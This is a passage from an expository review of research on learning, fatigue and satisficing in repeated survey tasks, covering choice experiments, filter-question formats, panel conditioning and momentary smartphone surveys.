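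In this example, fatigue is present from task 2, but learning outweighs it until the peak at task 6. A researcher who compares only the first and last tasks will find no change, and one who plots all 16 will probably report that fatigue began after task 6.

Several studies that Hess and colleagues review fit a pattern of learning followed by fatigue. Caussade and colleagues found learning over the first nine tasks and fatigue afterwards, and Hu put the turning point at six. Bech and colleagues gave people 5, 9, 13 or 17 tasks. Choices were less random with nine tasks than with five, but slightly more random with 17 than with five. Bateman and colleagues found nearly the reverse over 16 tasks, with the least reliable choices in the middle and the most reliable at the end. The turning points vary too much for any of them to serve as a safe number of tasks.

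People taking these surveys can learn more than how to use the screen. In another study by Bateman and colleagues, people repeatedly said what they would pay for unfamiliar goods. At first, their answers leaned towards the amount the survey suggested and contradicted each other when the question changed form. After several rounds, both problems had disappeared. Carelessness could explain the drop in contradictions, but it is hard to see how it would make people less influenced by a suggested amount.

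Researchers could separate learning from fatigue by giving half of the respondents ten practice tasks the day before. These respondents would start the main survey having done most of their learning, but without being tired. If the quality of their choices declined from the first task onwards while everyone else's improved at first, fatigue would have been present from the start.

### When repeated choices did get worse

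Answers sometimes get worse when people make repeated choices. In *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, Savage and Waldman (2008) asked people, some by mail and some online, to choose between high-speed internet services. The online respondents' answers got worse as the survey went on, while the mail respondents answered consistently throughout.

Answering online can't by itself cause a decline, since the 30 pairs of candidates also appeared on a screen. People with a paper questionnaire can put it down, finish it later and correct an early answer once they understand the task better. A question's position is therefore a weaker guide to when it was answered than it is online, where each answer leads straight to the next screen. People who return paper surveys may also be more patient.

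The 1994 result may have come from that survey's design. It showed each person pairs drawn from nine alternatives until their full order of preference was clear. The same alternatives could therefore keep coming back, and Hess and colleagues suggest that this bored people. The last tasks may also have come mainly from people whose order took longest to establish. If those people chose more erratically from the start, late choices would look more random even if nobody's behavior had changed.

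### A yes that brings three more questions

Choosing the candidate on the left takes as much work as choosing the one on the right. With filter questions, answering yes takes more work, because only a yes leads to follow-up questions. *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) gives an example with three filters, which ask whether a person has ever held a full-time job, held a part-time job or been self-employed. Each yes leads to questions about the dates, the weekly hours and the industry.

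Suppose a woman has had a full-time job, had a part-time job and been self-employed, and a survey asks about each with a filter question and three follow-ups. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come straight after each filter. She says yes to the full-time job and answers three more questions, then does the same for the part-time job. By the time she reaches self-employment, she knows that a yes will lead to three more questions. If she says no, she answers 9 questions in total instead of 12. In the grouped format, she says yes to all three filters before she sees any follow-ups, so she answers all 12 questions.

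The honest workload is identical in both formats, so failing memory should affect them about equally.

Eckman and colleagues used this design on a larger scale when they checked answers against administrative records. Bach and colleagues describe 18 filter questions about clothing, jobs and sources of income, with four follow-ups for each yes. Someone whose true answer was yes to nine of the filters faced 54 questions if she answered honestly, and 18 if she said no to everything. Answers to the grouped filters were more accurate, which is the best evidence that the missing yeses were true answers.

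But an earlier experiment, *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, found no sign that grouping made the filter answers more accurate, although the format did affect them. It could check only some of the questions against outside information. More follow-up answers were also missing in the grouped format, so grouping has a drawback even where it improves the accuracy of the filter answers.

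One reason may be that people who would have said no to avoid the follow-ups in the interleafed format say yes in the grouped format, then refuse to answer the follow-ups. Another may be that returning to a job or purchase after a dozen other questions takes more effort. Even with a higher rate of missing answers, the grouped format can give a researcher details from more people. Suppose that 40 people in 100 report a purchase in the interleafed format and 2 of them give no details, while 50 report one in the grouped format and 7 give none. The share without details rises from 5% to 14%, but the researcher has details from 43 people instead of 38.

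A similar problem arises with looping questions, which collect the same details about each of several jobs or bank accounts. Eckman describes a web survey, linked to administrative records, in which the format affected how many events people reported and the quality of the details. Ambler and colleagues used this kind of loop in Ghana to ask about each household member.

### Whether the cost of an answer explains the difference

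In the position experiments, losses were largest where people could save effort by reporting less. If people are also saving effort in repeated tasks, their answers should stay stable when every answer takes the same effort, and they should drift away from an answer that takes more. The evidence supports some of this explanation's predictions better than others.

If people learn to avoid follow-ups, answers in the interleafed and grouped formats should differ little at the first filter question, when nobody yet knows that a yes leads to more questions, and differ more later on. *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* found that the gap grew with the number of filters and was larger when the follow-ups were more difficult. Both results are expected if people consider how much work a yes will bring. But growth alone could also come from fatigue, if tired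 people are keener to avoid work, so the effect of difficulty is the more useful result.

In *Motivated Misreporting in Smartphone Surveys*, Daikeler, Bach and colleagues randomly assigned 3,517 members of a German online panel to answer on a computer or a phone. Small screens and slow-loading pages should make each follow-up more of a nuisance on a phone, so phone users should say "no" more often. People on both devices reported less in the interleafed format than in the grouped one, but there was no difference between the devices. Phone users did give poorer answers to the follow-ups, especially in the grouped format.

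Daikeler and colleagues had expected more avoidance on phones. Perhaps people respond more to the number of extra questions, which they can see at once, than to how tedious each one will be. But that wouldn't explain why difficult follow-ups made a difference in the earlier experiment. The extra trouble of using a phone may have been too small to matter, or phone users may have saved their effort on the follow-ups instead.

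Bach and colleagues found only limited evidence that avoidance is more common among people who were reluctant to take part. They estimated how likely each person had been to respond, then compared the format gap for reluctant and willing respondents in four datasets from the Netherlands, the United States and Germany. The finding suggests that cooperative respondents also avoid questions. It could also mean that the estimates of reluctance were a poor guide to how much people minded an extra question, since they were based on people's known characteristics.

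People may remember in later rounds that answering "yes" to a filter question leads to follow-ups, which is why Eckman and Kreuter (2013), in *Motivated Underreporting*, repeated the Dutch experiment a month later. But people can also underreport in their first interview. In the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which has many filter questions with follow-ups, Eckman estimates that households underreport purchases by about 5 percentage points in the first wave, presumably in part because they forget some.

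The other half of the explanation, that answers stay stable when every option takes equal effort, is too strong. Savage and Waldman's online respondents gave worse answers as they went on, although no internet service took longer to choose than another. Respondents can still save effort by reading less, and their choices then usually become more random or follow a simple rule, such as picking the option on the left. With filter questions, the same answer always saves effort, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

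Choice experiments ask what people would prefer, and filter questions ask what they have done, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of extra work. To do that, researchers could rerun the candidate experiment and give a random half of the respondents three extra questions whenever they chose the candidate on the left. If those respondents increasingly chose the candidate on the right over 30 tasks and the others didn't, the extra work would be the only plausible cause. Researchers could run the same test with the claims handler's software, with one group writing a reason for every decision and another only when they reject the recommendation.

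## Panels that question the same people for months or years

Tiredness from thirty tasks in a row should be gone by the next day. Panels survey the same people every few weeks, months or years, in rounds called waves, so they are a poor way to study this tiredness. They are better suited to finding lasting changes, such as boredom with the whole project or habits picked up in earlier waves.

Panel conditioning sometimes occurs because earlier participation changed the person's life. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Bach and Eckman of unemployed people in an employment survey. Over successive waves, more of them reported joining government job programmes, and administrative records confirmed that they had. Although their answers were accurate, they had come to represent unemployed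 people outside the panel poorly.

### What people learn from earlier waves

Panel members learn how surveys work and what particular questions ask, and both kinds of learning can make their answers better or worse. Experienced respondents may trust the organisation enough to admit to things they hid the first time, but they may also have learned that nobody objects when they rush. NORC, an American survey organisation, warns that some panel members learn to get through questionnaires quickly just to collect the payment.

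Lipps (2014) found that in a nationally representative telephone panel in Switzerland, "don't know" answers to the same political questions generally became rarer the longer people had been in the panel. The decline was clearest among young people, people new to the country and foreigners answering in a foreign language, and it came partly from people learning to understand the questions better. If tired people use "don't know" to avoid thinking, response fatigue should have made these answers more common.

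### Why veterans and newcomers are hard to compare

The survivorship effect can also distort measurements of panel conditioning that compare long-standing members with new recruits on the same questionnaire, because the long-standing members are the ones who didn't quit. Suppose that a panel recruits 1,000 people, of whom 200 rush through surveys, and that half of the rushers and a quarter of the others leave within a year. Rushers would then make up 100 of the 700 remaining members, or 14%, compared with 20% of a new group of recruits. Experience would appear to have made people more careful, although nobody had changed. If careful people had been more likely to leave, the comparison would mislead in the other direction.

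Researchers can weight experienced panel members to match new ones on age or education, but this doesn't help much if patience varies among people of the same age and education. They can also follow the same individuals over time, which avoids comparing different people, but then answers may change because the world changed between waves. The best solution is to decide at random who gets more surveys, although people may still drop out of the groups at different rates.

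### Six waves in Germany

Kraemer and colleagues randomly assigned members of a commercial German online panel to four groups of about 440 people each and ran six survey waves between October 2020 and December 2021. Two groups received a survey every month and two about every three months. At each frequency, one group answered the same six target questions in every wave, while the other answered questions on different topics until the last wave, when it first got the target questions.

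In each wave, people were randomly assigned one of two versions of each target question. One question was whether the state should provide adequate housing or individuals should take care of their own. In the first wave, 78% chose the state when that option came first and 50% when it came second. The two groups should have held the same opinions on average, so the gap of 28 percentage points shows how strongly the order influenced the answers. A second question, about whether most people can be trusted, tested the order of options in the same way.

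Two more pairs measured the tendency to agree. When asked to agree or disagree that most men are emotionally better suited to politics than most women, 23% agreed, but only 8% chose men when the options were men, women or both equally. In each of the last two pairs, one version offered a "don't know" option and the other left it out. This is the weakest of the three measures because, as Kraemer and colleagues acknowledge, some people who choose "don't know" have thought about the question and have no opinion.

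The method can't identify which individuals were satisficing, but it doesn't have to. It also avoids the problem that a person may sincerely hold the first opinion on the list. The table shows the gap between versions, in percentage points, among the 271 people who got the target questions every month and completed all six waves. The last row is the simple average of the six gaps.

| Question | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Wave 5 | Wave 6 |
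|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing (order of options) | 28.0 | 18.0 | 21.4 | 15.5 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Trust (order of options) | 7.7 | 2.5 | −4.0 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Women in politics (agreeing) | 14.9 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 8.3 | 16.8 |
| Causes of crime (agreeing) | 13.3 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 13.9 |
| Courts ("don't know") | 9.3 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Government leaders ("don't know") | 16.6 | 19.9 | 22.4 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 10.7 |
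| Average | 15.0 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 12.1 |

Satisficing appeared in every wave and didn't increase over time. If anything, average satisficing was highest in the first wave, perhaps partly because that questionnaire took about 35 minutes instead of 15.

The individual rows vary a lot because each version had only about 135 respondents. The average is steadier, but two waves would still have to differ by roughly 5 or 6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The experiment therefore makes a large increase in these forms of satisficing implausible, but a rise of 2 or 3 points after the second wave could easily have gone undetected.

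In the last wave, Kraemer and colleagues compared people answering the target questions for the sixth time with people answering them for the first time. Both groups had equal experience of surveys, so any difference would have come from learning the content. They found no difference, whether the surveys were monthly or three-monthly. This estimate is also imprecise. Satisficing among people who knew the questions could have been anywhere from less than half to about one and a half times as strong as among the others.

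Repeating the questions didn't clearly increase dropout either. By the sixth wave, dropout in the groups surveyed monthly was about two percentage points higher with repeated questions than with changing ones. In the groups surveyed every three months, it was three points lower.

Kraemer and colleagues checked whether the people who left were the ones whose answers were getting worse. In the waves the leavers did complete, their satisficing was not significantly different from that of the people who stayed, on the four questions that could be tested. This is reassuring about who left, but it can't show how they would have answered in the waves they missed.

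A more serious limitation is that all the respondents already belonged to a commercial panel, so many had probably taken dozens of surveys before the first wave. If people learn to cut corners in their first few surveys, these respondents would have learned to do so before the study began, as Kraemer and colleagues acknowledge. As a benchmark, they used the GESIS Panel, which a German research institute recruited at random from population registers. In an early wave of that panel, the same six pairs of questions produced gaps of 6 to 25 points, so satisficing also occurs outside commercial panels.

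### Seven years of grids in the Netherlands

The clearest evidence that answers get worse comes from a much longer panel. Schonlau and Toepoel (2015), in *Straightlining in Web survey panels over time*, used the Dutch LISS panel, which began in 2007 with a random sample of households. Its members answer online surveys every month and are paid €15 an hour. Some questionnaires repeat the same grids every year, so Schonlau and Toepoel could track straightlining over six or seven annual waves.

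They separated grids in which identical ratings are plausible from those in which they aren't. A person who isn't religious can sincerely answer "no" to every item about belief in Adam and Eve, the Bible and prayer. It is much harder to believe that someone has exactly the same confidence, on an 11-point scale, in the Dutch parliament, the United Nations and 14 other institutions. The table shows the percentage of respondents who straightlined in some of these grids.

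| Grid | Identical ratings plausible? | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 4 | Wave 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in institutions | No | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Another grid about politics | No | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Liking for complex problems | No | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Health | No | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Attendance at performances | Yes | 14.5 | 15.3 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| Religious beliefs | Yes | 26.5 | 26.5 | 28.1 | 31.0 |

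The plausible grids are poor evidence of satisficing. People may have gone to fewer concerts and plays over those years, or become less religious, either of which would produce more rows of "no". The rise in the other grids is better evidence, because real changes in opinion could hardly produce it and it remained after Schonlau and Toepoel adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. Health is an exception, perhaps because people find questions about their own bodies more concrete than questions about institutions.

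Much of the increase in straightlining in the two politics grids came between the first and second waves, and it had mostly stopped by the fourth. Schonlau and Toepoel suggest that the novelty of belonging to a panel wears off, which fits the timing better than a loss of patience that grows with every survey. In a different set of questions, which asks members to evaluate the surveys they have just taken, straightlining rose for about four years, to around 8%, and then dipped slightly.

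In the income grid, straightlining hardly changed overall, but the share of missing answers rose from 4% in the second wave to 17% in the third and stayed there. Schonlau and Toepoel interpret this as another form of satisficing. A change in how the questionnaire handled the question could also explain such a large increase in one year with no further rise.

Schonlau and Toepoel didn't model dropout, and the panel added new members in 2009 and again in 2010 and 2011, so later waves did not contain the same people as the first. If reluctant members straightlined more and left sooner, the true increase was larger than the table shows. Even so, straightlining remained rare. Around wave 6, about 97 people in 100 still varied their ratings in the grids where variation was expected.

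This is consistent with the German experiment. Straightlining in the confidence grid rose by about two points, which Schonlau and Toepoel could detect because more than 5,000 people answered in a typical wave. Kraemer and colleagues would have missed a change of that size. They also measured other kinds of satisficing, over little more than a year.

### Faster veterans

*Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2024) compared three cohorts that joined the GESIS Panel at different times. Speeding was on average 6.0 percentage points more common among highly experienced members than among those with little experience. The highly experienced members were also more likely to refuse sensitive questions, which is evidence against the idea that people become more open as they come to trust a survey.

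Experienced members needed less time than others, even after the researchers controlled for speeding. The researchers consider this an improvement because they believe these members had become more efficient. It may well be a practice effect. Experienced members did not differ significantly from others in "don't know" answers, uniform ratings, or choices of the first or middle option, which gives some support to the view that their faster answers are an improvement.

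But the veterans had stayed for years, so their speed may reflect the kind of person who stays. Experienced respondents don't always speed, either. Schonlau and Toepoel cite one group of Dutch commercial panels in which experience was associated with speeding, another panel that showed no such link, and an American election study in which experienced respondents took slightly longer.

In *Panel Effects*, Sun, Tourangeau and Presser (2018) followed members of two panels that differed sharply in response rates and in members' survey experience. They asked respondents the same mixed set of questions in up to three rounds, mostly compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones, and found little evidence that the data got better or worse. Three rounds may be too few to produce a change, but the result fits the German experiment.

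### Sixteen extra surveys in a pandemic

When the coronavirus reached Germany in 2020, the German Internet Panel was surveying its members every two months. Its researchers wanted weekly data and collected it as part of an experiment. They randomly chose seven-eighths of the 6,397 members to receive an extra ten-minute survey every week for 16 weeks. The other 799 received only the usual surveys.

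Cornesse and colleagues then looked for differences between the two groups in the regular surveys over the next year and a half. They ran 112 tests on 86 questions, and five differences remained after a strict correction for the number of tests. Four were about the pandemic, and the fifth was about feeling depressed, which had also been a topic of the weekly surveys. People who had taken the weekly surveys felt less personally threatened by the virus, by 0.8 points on an 11-point scale, but reported more concern about it in general.

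Cornesse and colleagues seem too dismissive when they conclude that conditioning was a minor issue and that most of the differences they found before correcting for multiple testing were probably products of running so many tests. Without the correction, 21 of the 112 tests were significant, whereas chance alone would produce five or six. This comparison is rough, because the tests weren't independent of each other and the 21 came from models without demographic controls. But a correction strict enough to exclude nearly all false alarms will also discard small real effects. The pattern by topic also suggests that some of the effects were real, since 8 of the 22 tests on questions that mentioned the pandemic were significant, compared with 7 of the 61 on unrelated questions.

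In the main analysis, the group with extra surveys included only people who had completed at least one of them, while the comparison group included everyone who hadn't been invited. The comparison group therefore still contained people who would have ignored the weekly invitations. If depressed people were less likely to take weekly surveys, the extra-survey group would look less depressed even if the surveys hadn't improved anyone's mood. The two groups were similar in age, sex, education and household size, and the researchers repeated the analysis with everyone who had been invited as a robustness check.

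The experiment provides little evidence about effort, because Cornesse and colleagues compared people's answers and didn't measure speeding or straightlining. It does provide some evidence about willingness to take part. Members who had been offered the weekly surveys were less likely to take part in three of the ten regular waves from March 2020 onwards. Two of those three waves came more than half a year after the weekly surveys had ended. The groups took part at similar rates in the other seven. A ninefold increase in the number of surveys may thus have made members slightly less willing to take part, but it didn't drive large numbers of them away.

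### Lower reports in Pew's panel

Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) is about the American Trends Panel, whose members receive about two surveys a month. Members who joined in 2014 and were still active in October 2020 had taken an average of 58 surveys.

In November 2019, all members of Pew's panel answered a survey about news. Pew then chose 1,000 of them at random and sent them no more surveys on that subject until August 2020, while inviting the other 10,855 to six more about news and media. In August, both groups answered some of the original questions again, and newly recruited members answered them too.

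People who got the extra surveys reported less interest in politics, although Pew had worried that questions about politics would increase it. Of those who got the extra surveys, 50% said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of those who did not get them. Answers about how often people talked about politics changed more quickly. Among new recruits, 24% said they did so nearly every day, compared with 18% of existing members who had received few questions on the subject.

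Pew Research Center thinks the lower figures are probably more accurate. It argues that people like to appear well informed but become more honest as they come to trust the organisation. Its surveys also rarely add follow-up questions in response to an answer, so people gain little by claiming less to avoid them. Pew concedes that fatigue or rushing could also be responsible.

The random assignment establishes that repeated questions lowered reports of following the news. It can't establish whether the lower reports were more accurate, because Pew had no record of how much news anyone followed. Pew also made harm hard to find by counting an increase as damage and a decrease as most likely an improvement. In the position experiments in Liberia, Malawi and Ethiopia, falling reports were the main symptom of fatigue. Pew's reading is still plausible, since saying that one follows the news "most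 of the time" takes no more effort than saying one doesn't.

Pew also compared cohorts who joined in different years. Most differences were small and inconsistent, but the newest members were regularly less likely to be registered to vote. In October 2018, 76% of that year's recruits were registered, compared with 79% to 82% of earlier ones. Pew thinks that joining the panel reminds people to register. That would be a real change in behaviour, like that of the unemployed people who joined job programmes. Alternatively, unregistered people may leave the panel sooner, and Pew's weights for dropout may not fully correct for this. Pew found no sign that membership changed whether people voted.

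### People who take surveys for a living

Some people belong to many panels at once and answer surveys for hours a day. Researchers used to estimate how many there are by asking respondents, which is unreliable because respondents can guess that a researcher would prefer someone who has taken fewer surveys. A team of political scientists instead asked people in three American samples from 2018 and 2019 to donate their web browsing histories. The samples came from Facebook advertisements, Lucid (a marketplace that gathers respondents from other companies), and the polling firm YouGov.

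| | Facebook | Lucid | YouGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who donated enough data | 707 | 2,222 | 957 |
| Share of web visits that went to survey sites | 10% | 55% | 24% |
| Share of people with over 100 such visits a day | 1.7% | 34.7% | 7.6% |
| Share who tried to take some questionnaire more than once | 27% | 72% | 15% |

The researchers called anyone with over 100 visits a day a professional, but a visit may be to a page where someone signs up or collects a reward, rather than a completed survey. People who sell their answers may also be unusually willing to sell their browsing data. Under a more pessimistic assumption about this, the share of professionals in the Lucid sample falls to about 20%. These figures are seven or eight years old, so they are weak evidence of how common professionals are today.

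The typical professional finished the researchers' own questionnaire in 7% less time than the typical non-professional in the Lucid sample, 13% less in the Facebook sample and 19% less in the YouGov sample. In all three samples, professionals also straightlined more often in grids where some items pointed in opposite directions, but the difference was statistically significant only in the YouGov sample, and there only under one definition of a professional.

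The best test was whether people gave similar answers to the same question months later, since someone who ticks boxes at random will contradict herself. Across dozens of questions in each sample, professionals were no less stable than anyone else. The Facebook sample had only about a dozen professionals (1.7% of 707), so its result means little, but the Lucid sample had several hundred. Like other measures of consistency, stability can't detect people who always tick the same option, but these results make it unlikely that many professionals were answering at random.

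These findings are not evidence of how experience changes people, because nobody assigned these respondents to take surveys all day, and they may have been fast readers before they started. The repeated attempts are more worrying than the speed, because a person who completes the same questionnaire twice counts as two respondents, however carefully she answers. Some of those attempts will have failed, since many questionnaires block a second try.

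### Which harms hold up across panels

Panels certainly lose people, and in the German experiment more than a third were gone after six waves.

Faster answering is the most commonly found change among experienced respondents, though it doesn't appear in every panel. It also rests on the weakest study designs. The studies that found it compared veterans with newcomers, or professionals with everyone else, and the experiments that assigned experience at random didn't measure speed. This evidence shows that experienced people are often faster, but it gives much less reason to think that experience made them faster or that their answers got worse.

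The effect of panel experience on straightlining varies by panel and by grid. Straightlining rose in a large Dutch panel whose members had years of practice, but did not differ significantly between cohorts in the GESIS Panel. Panel members have not clearly become more likely to agree, pick the first option or say "don't know". Changes in what people report occur mostly on subjects that earlier surveys asked about repeatedly, and may be improvements.

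The constant level of satisficing is a bigger problem than its growth. In the first German wave, the wording or order of a question shifted answers by an average of 15 points, while several years of membership in the Dutch panel raised straightlining by about 2 points in the most affected grids. Panel operators would probably gain more from rewriting their agree/disagree questions, as Kraemer and colleagues recommend, than from replacing long-standing members.

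## Short questionnaires answered several times a day

Panel members have weeks or months between questionnaires, but people in a momentary survey have only a few hours. Several times a day, their phone prompts them to answer a short questionnaire about what they are doing or how they feel. Researchers use this method because people can report their mood better at the time than days later. In *Intensive longitudinal methods in work and organizational psychology* (2026), Sonnentag and colleagues explain that it suits the study of work, where experiences can differ from hour to hour.

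Like these questionnaires, the claims handler's reasoning prompts are short, nearly identical each time, and repeatedly interrupt what she is doing. But she has to write reasons instead of tapping a rating, and she gets 60 prompts a day, compared with between three and nine in the main experiments on momentary surveys.

### Faster answers within two days

People get faster at momentary surveys almost immediately. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, plotted average response times for 22,531 prompts from 706 adults, who could complete up to 42 prompts in a week. Response times fell by 32% over the week. Most of the drop came during the first nine prompts, which is about a day and a half at six prompts a day.

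Like the early drop in the eye-tracking experiment, this looks more like practice than growing tiredness. But the shape of the curve doesn't prove that, because novelty can also wear off quickly. In the Dutch panel, much of the rise in straightlining came between the first and second waves.

A rise in very fast answering is harder to explain as practice. Stone and colleagues cite a study in which it went from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires in seven days. They attribute the study to Ulitzsch, Nestler and colleagues (2024), *A screen-time-based mixture model for identifying and monitoring careless and insufficient effort*. That team designed their model to separate carelessness from familiarity and tried it on data from a German household panel.

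The model treats each screen time (how long a page of questions stays on the phone) as the result of either attentive or careless answering, and allows attentive times to get shorter as people become familiar with the questions. For example, if attentive people take 12 seconds on a screen at first and 7 seconds a week later, while careless people take 2, the model can classify the 7-second answers as practised and the 2-second answers as careless. It works well only if attentive and careless screen times are far enough apart.

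In an ordinary survey, an answer given faster than anyone could read the question is almost certainly careless. This is less certain in a momentary survey, because by the fortieth time a person may know the question by heart and answer truthfully without reading it. Some of the rise from 3% to 8% could therefore come from practice, but some probably comes from people rushing on purpose. Stone and colleagues describe interviews in which participants in a 12-month momentary survey said they had coped with the burden by answering quickly.

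Very fast answers are too rare to account for the overall gain in speed. If their share rose from 3% to 8% and they took no time at all, the average response time would fall by only about 5%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies, but it suggests that most of the 32% gain in speed came from people who were still answering in earnest.

Comparing answers with an outside measurement is a better test. Hernandez, Schneider and colleagues did this in *Comparisons of Self-Report With Objective Measurements Suggest Faster Responding but Little Change* (2024). In one of their datasets, people reported their blood glucose at the same time as a device measured it. They answered faster as the study went on, but how well their reports matched the device changed little. Blood glucose presumably matters more to the people reporting it than a mood rating does, so this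 may be a favourable case. Stone and colleagues cite a study of adolescents whose reports of their time on social media matched the objective record less well as the study went on.

### More prompts or longer questionnaires

Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, tested two ways to collect more answers per day, sending more questionnaires and making each one longer, in separate experiments with German students. In the first, 313 students got either three or nine questionnaires a day for a week, each with around 30 items. In the second, 282 students got three a day for 14 days, with either 33 or 82 items in each. The daily total was therefore about 90 or 270 items in the first experiment and about 100 or 250 in the second.

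The researchers measured burden on a seven-point scale at the end of each day. Compliance is the share of prompts that students completed through the last item. Mood variance measures how much each student's mood ratings varied across prompts.

| | 3 prompts a day | 9 prompts a day | 33 items | 82 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily burden (1 to 7) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Compliance | 71% | 68% | 75% | 72% |
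| Variance in mood | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.00 |

Students found nine prompts a day clearly more burdensome than three, but hardly minded questionnaires that took 3.9 minutes instead of 1.7. Hasselhorn and colleagues suggest that people mind being interrupted more than spending a few extra minutes once they have stopped to answer. Compliance was 3 percentage points lower with more prompts, and also with longer questionnaires, but chance could explain both differences. The estimate for more frequent prompts is fairly imprecise, so the true drop could be up to about 8 points.

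How burdensome nine prompts feel also depends on what people are used to. Students in the frequency experiment swapped schedules after the first week. Before the swap, the gap in burden between those getting nine prompts and those getting three was about 0.6 points. It grew to about 1.3 afterwards, based on the researchers' model, because nine prompts felt worse after a week of three and students coming from nine found three lighter. Accumulated fatigue alone would not explain this, since the students who moved to three prompts had already answered far more questionnaires.

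The longer questionnaires also reduced the variance in students' mood ratings by 16%. Students were more likely to be answering with less thought than to have become better at judging their mood from answering more questions. Better judgment would mean less random noise in the ratings, which should make it easier to see that students feel better when they behave in a more outgoing way. That relation was instead weaker with the 82-item questionnaire, with a slope of 0.47 compared with 0.65.

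Hasselhorn and colleagues found no clear drop in the variance of students' ratings of how outgoing they had been. They suggest that this is because those questions came at the start of the questionnaire and the mood questions near the end. That would fit the position experiments, but the evidence is weak, because the variance in these ratings did fall by about 11%, which is not very different from the 16% fall for mood. The frequency experiment doesn't rule out a similar effect either, since the variance in mood was 10% lower with nine prompts.

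### Experiments that disagree about carelessness

A later analysis of the frequency experiment found that nine prompts a day did not lead to more careless responding than three. It used several signs of carelessness to sort individual questionnaires into types, then grouped people by how often they produced each type. Hasselhorn (2023) reports the analysis in his dissertation, *The Effects of Design Choices in Ambulatory Assessment Studies on Participant Burden*, and it was published as *Modeling careless responding in ambulatory assessment studies using multilevel latent class analysis*.

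He examined response styles, such as a habit of choosing the ends of a scale whatever the question asks. These habits influenced answers more, relative to what the questions were meant to measure, when the questionnaire had 82 items. People can read every question and still fall back on such a habit, so it is closer to satisficing than to careless responding. He did not test whether longer questionnaires made people careless.

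Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, in *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden, compliance*, randomly assigned 163 students in Belgium to answer questionnaires of 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day for 14 days. The longer questionnaire increased perceived burden by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale and lowered compliance. Among women who got three prompts a day, for example, estimated compliance was 84% with the longer questionnaire and 89% with the shorter one. Students given the longer questionnaire also reported paying slightly less attention, by 0.24 points out of seven. Frequency had no clear effect on any of these outcomes overall.

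The two teams therefore reached opposite conclusions about burden. Frequency may have seemed harmless in Belgium because Eisele and colleagues paid participants 40, 60 or 80 euros depending on the number of prompts, whereas Hasselhorn and colleagues offered both groups the same amount. Length may have mattered more in Belgium because students had only 90 seconds to start each questionnaire. Participants in the German length experiment had 45 minutes, so someone who was cooking could finish cooking before answering.

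Different analyses of the Belgian data also reach opposite conclusions about carelessness. Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design on careless and insufficient*, reanalysed the data with the screen-time model and found that more frequent prompts increased carelessness, while longer questionnaires did not. Their results held when they changed details of the model.

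But the model's estimates of carelessness were not substantially related to how attentive students said they were, whether they passed attention checks, whether their answers followed suspicious patterns or how many prompts they answered. Ulitzsch and colleagues suggest that people may use different strategies for frequent prompts and for long questionnaires. Alternatively, the model may have classified some effects of practice as carelessness. Someone who gets nine prompts a day for 14 days sees the questions up to 126 times, compared with up to 42 times for someone who gets three. If the model doesn't fully allow for familiarity, its estimates of carelessness will be highest, and rise most steeply, among the people with the most practice.

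The other measures also have problems. Students who aren't paying attention may not report it accurately. The students failed only 19 of 528 attention checks, too few to compare the groups. *Identifying careless responding in ecological momentary assessment* (2025) compared 13 detection methods on 206,318 observations from 1,194 people, and the methods gave very different results. The disagreement over the Belgian data may therefore come from the choice of measure as much as from the students' behaviour.

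Comparisons between studies mostly suggest that prompt frequency has little effect on compliance. Hasselhorn lists six analyses that found no link, including a recent meta-analysis by Wrzus and Neubauer, and one that found lower compliance with more prompts. For questionnaire length, he lists five that found no link and one that found lower compliance with longer questionnaires. Such comparisons can easily miss an effect because researchers often shorten their questionnaires when they send more of them, as Eisele and colleagues point out.

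The case against long questionnaires is somewhat stronger than the case against frequent prompts, because long questionnaires made answers less informative in one experiment and lowered compliance in the other. The best-supported drawback of frequent prompts is that people find them annoying. Neither did dramatic harm in these experiments, although the combination may be worse. The only two Belgian students who dropped out during the two weeks had both been getting 60 items nine times a day.

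### Within the day or from one day to the next

The timing of a decline is a clue to its cause. Tiredness should build up from morning to evening, whereas boredom with the study or a habit of answering quickly should carry over to the next day.

Most of the evidence points to a decline from day to day. In the Belgian data, Ulitzsch and colleagues found that more frequent prompts made carelessness rise more sharply across days, but not within the day. Compliance also fell over the 14 days, from an estimated 91% to 84% among women who got the short questionnaire three times a day. Pihlajamäki and colleagues, in *An Investigation of the Temporal Dynamics of Careless Responding Across Different Populations* (2026), followed four possible signs of carelessness in community, student and clinical samples. They found increases across days and also changes within the day. A change within the day isn't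 necessarily due to fatigue, because it could be a rise, a fall or a dip around lunchtime.

Daily routines can produce such changes. *The Feasibility of Smartwatch Micro–Ecological Momentary Assessment for Tracking Eating Patterns* tested smartwatch prompts on 82 Malaysian children and adolescents. Their median response rate fell from 83% on the first day to 58% on the seventh. They were least likely to respond at breakfast time, when the day's prompts had hardly begun. Compared with breakfast time, the odds of a response were 69% higher at lunchtime and 27% higher in the evening. Fatigue could explain the fall after lunch but not the low point in the morning. Both could arise because children do different things at different times of day.

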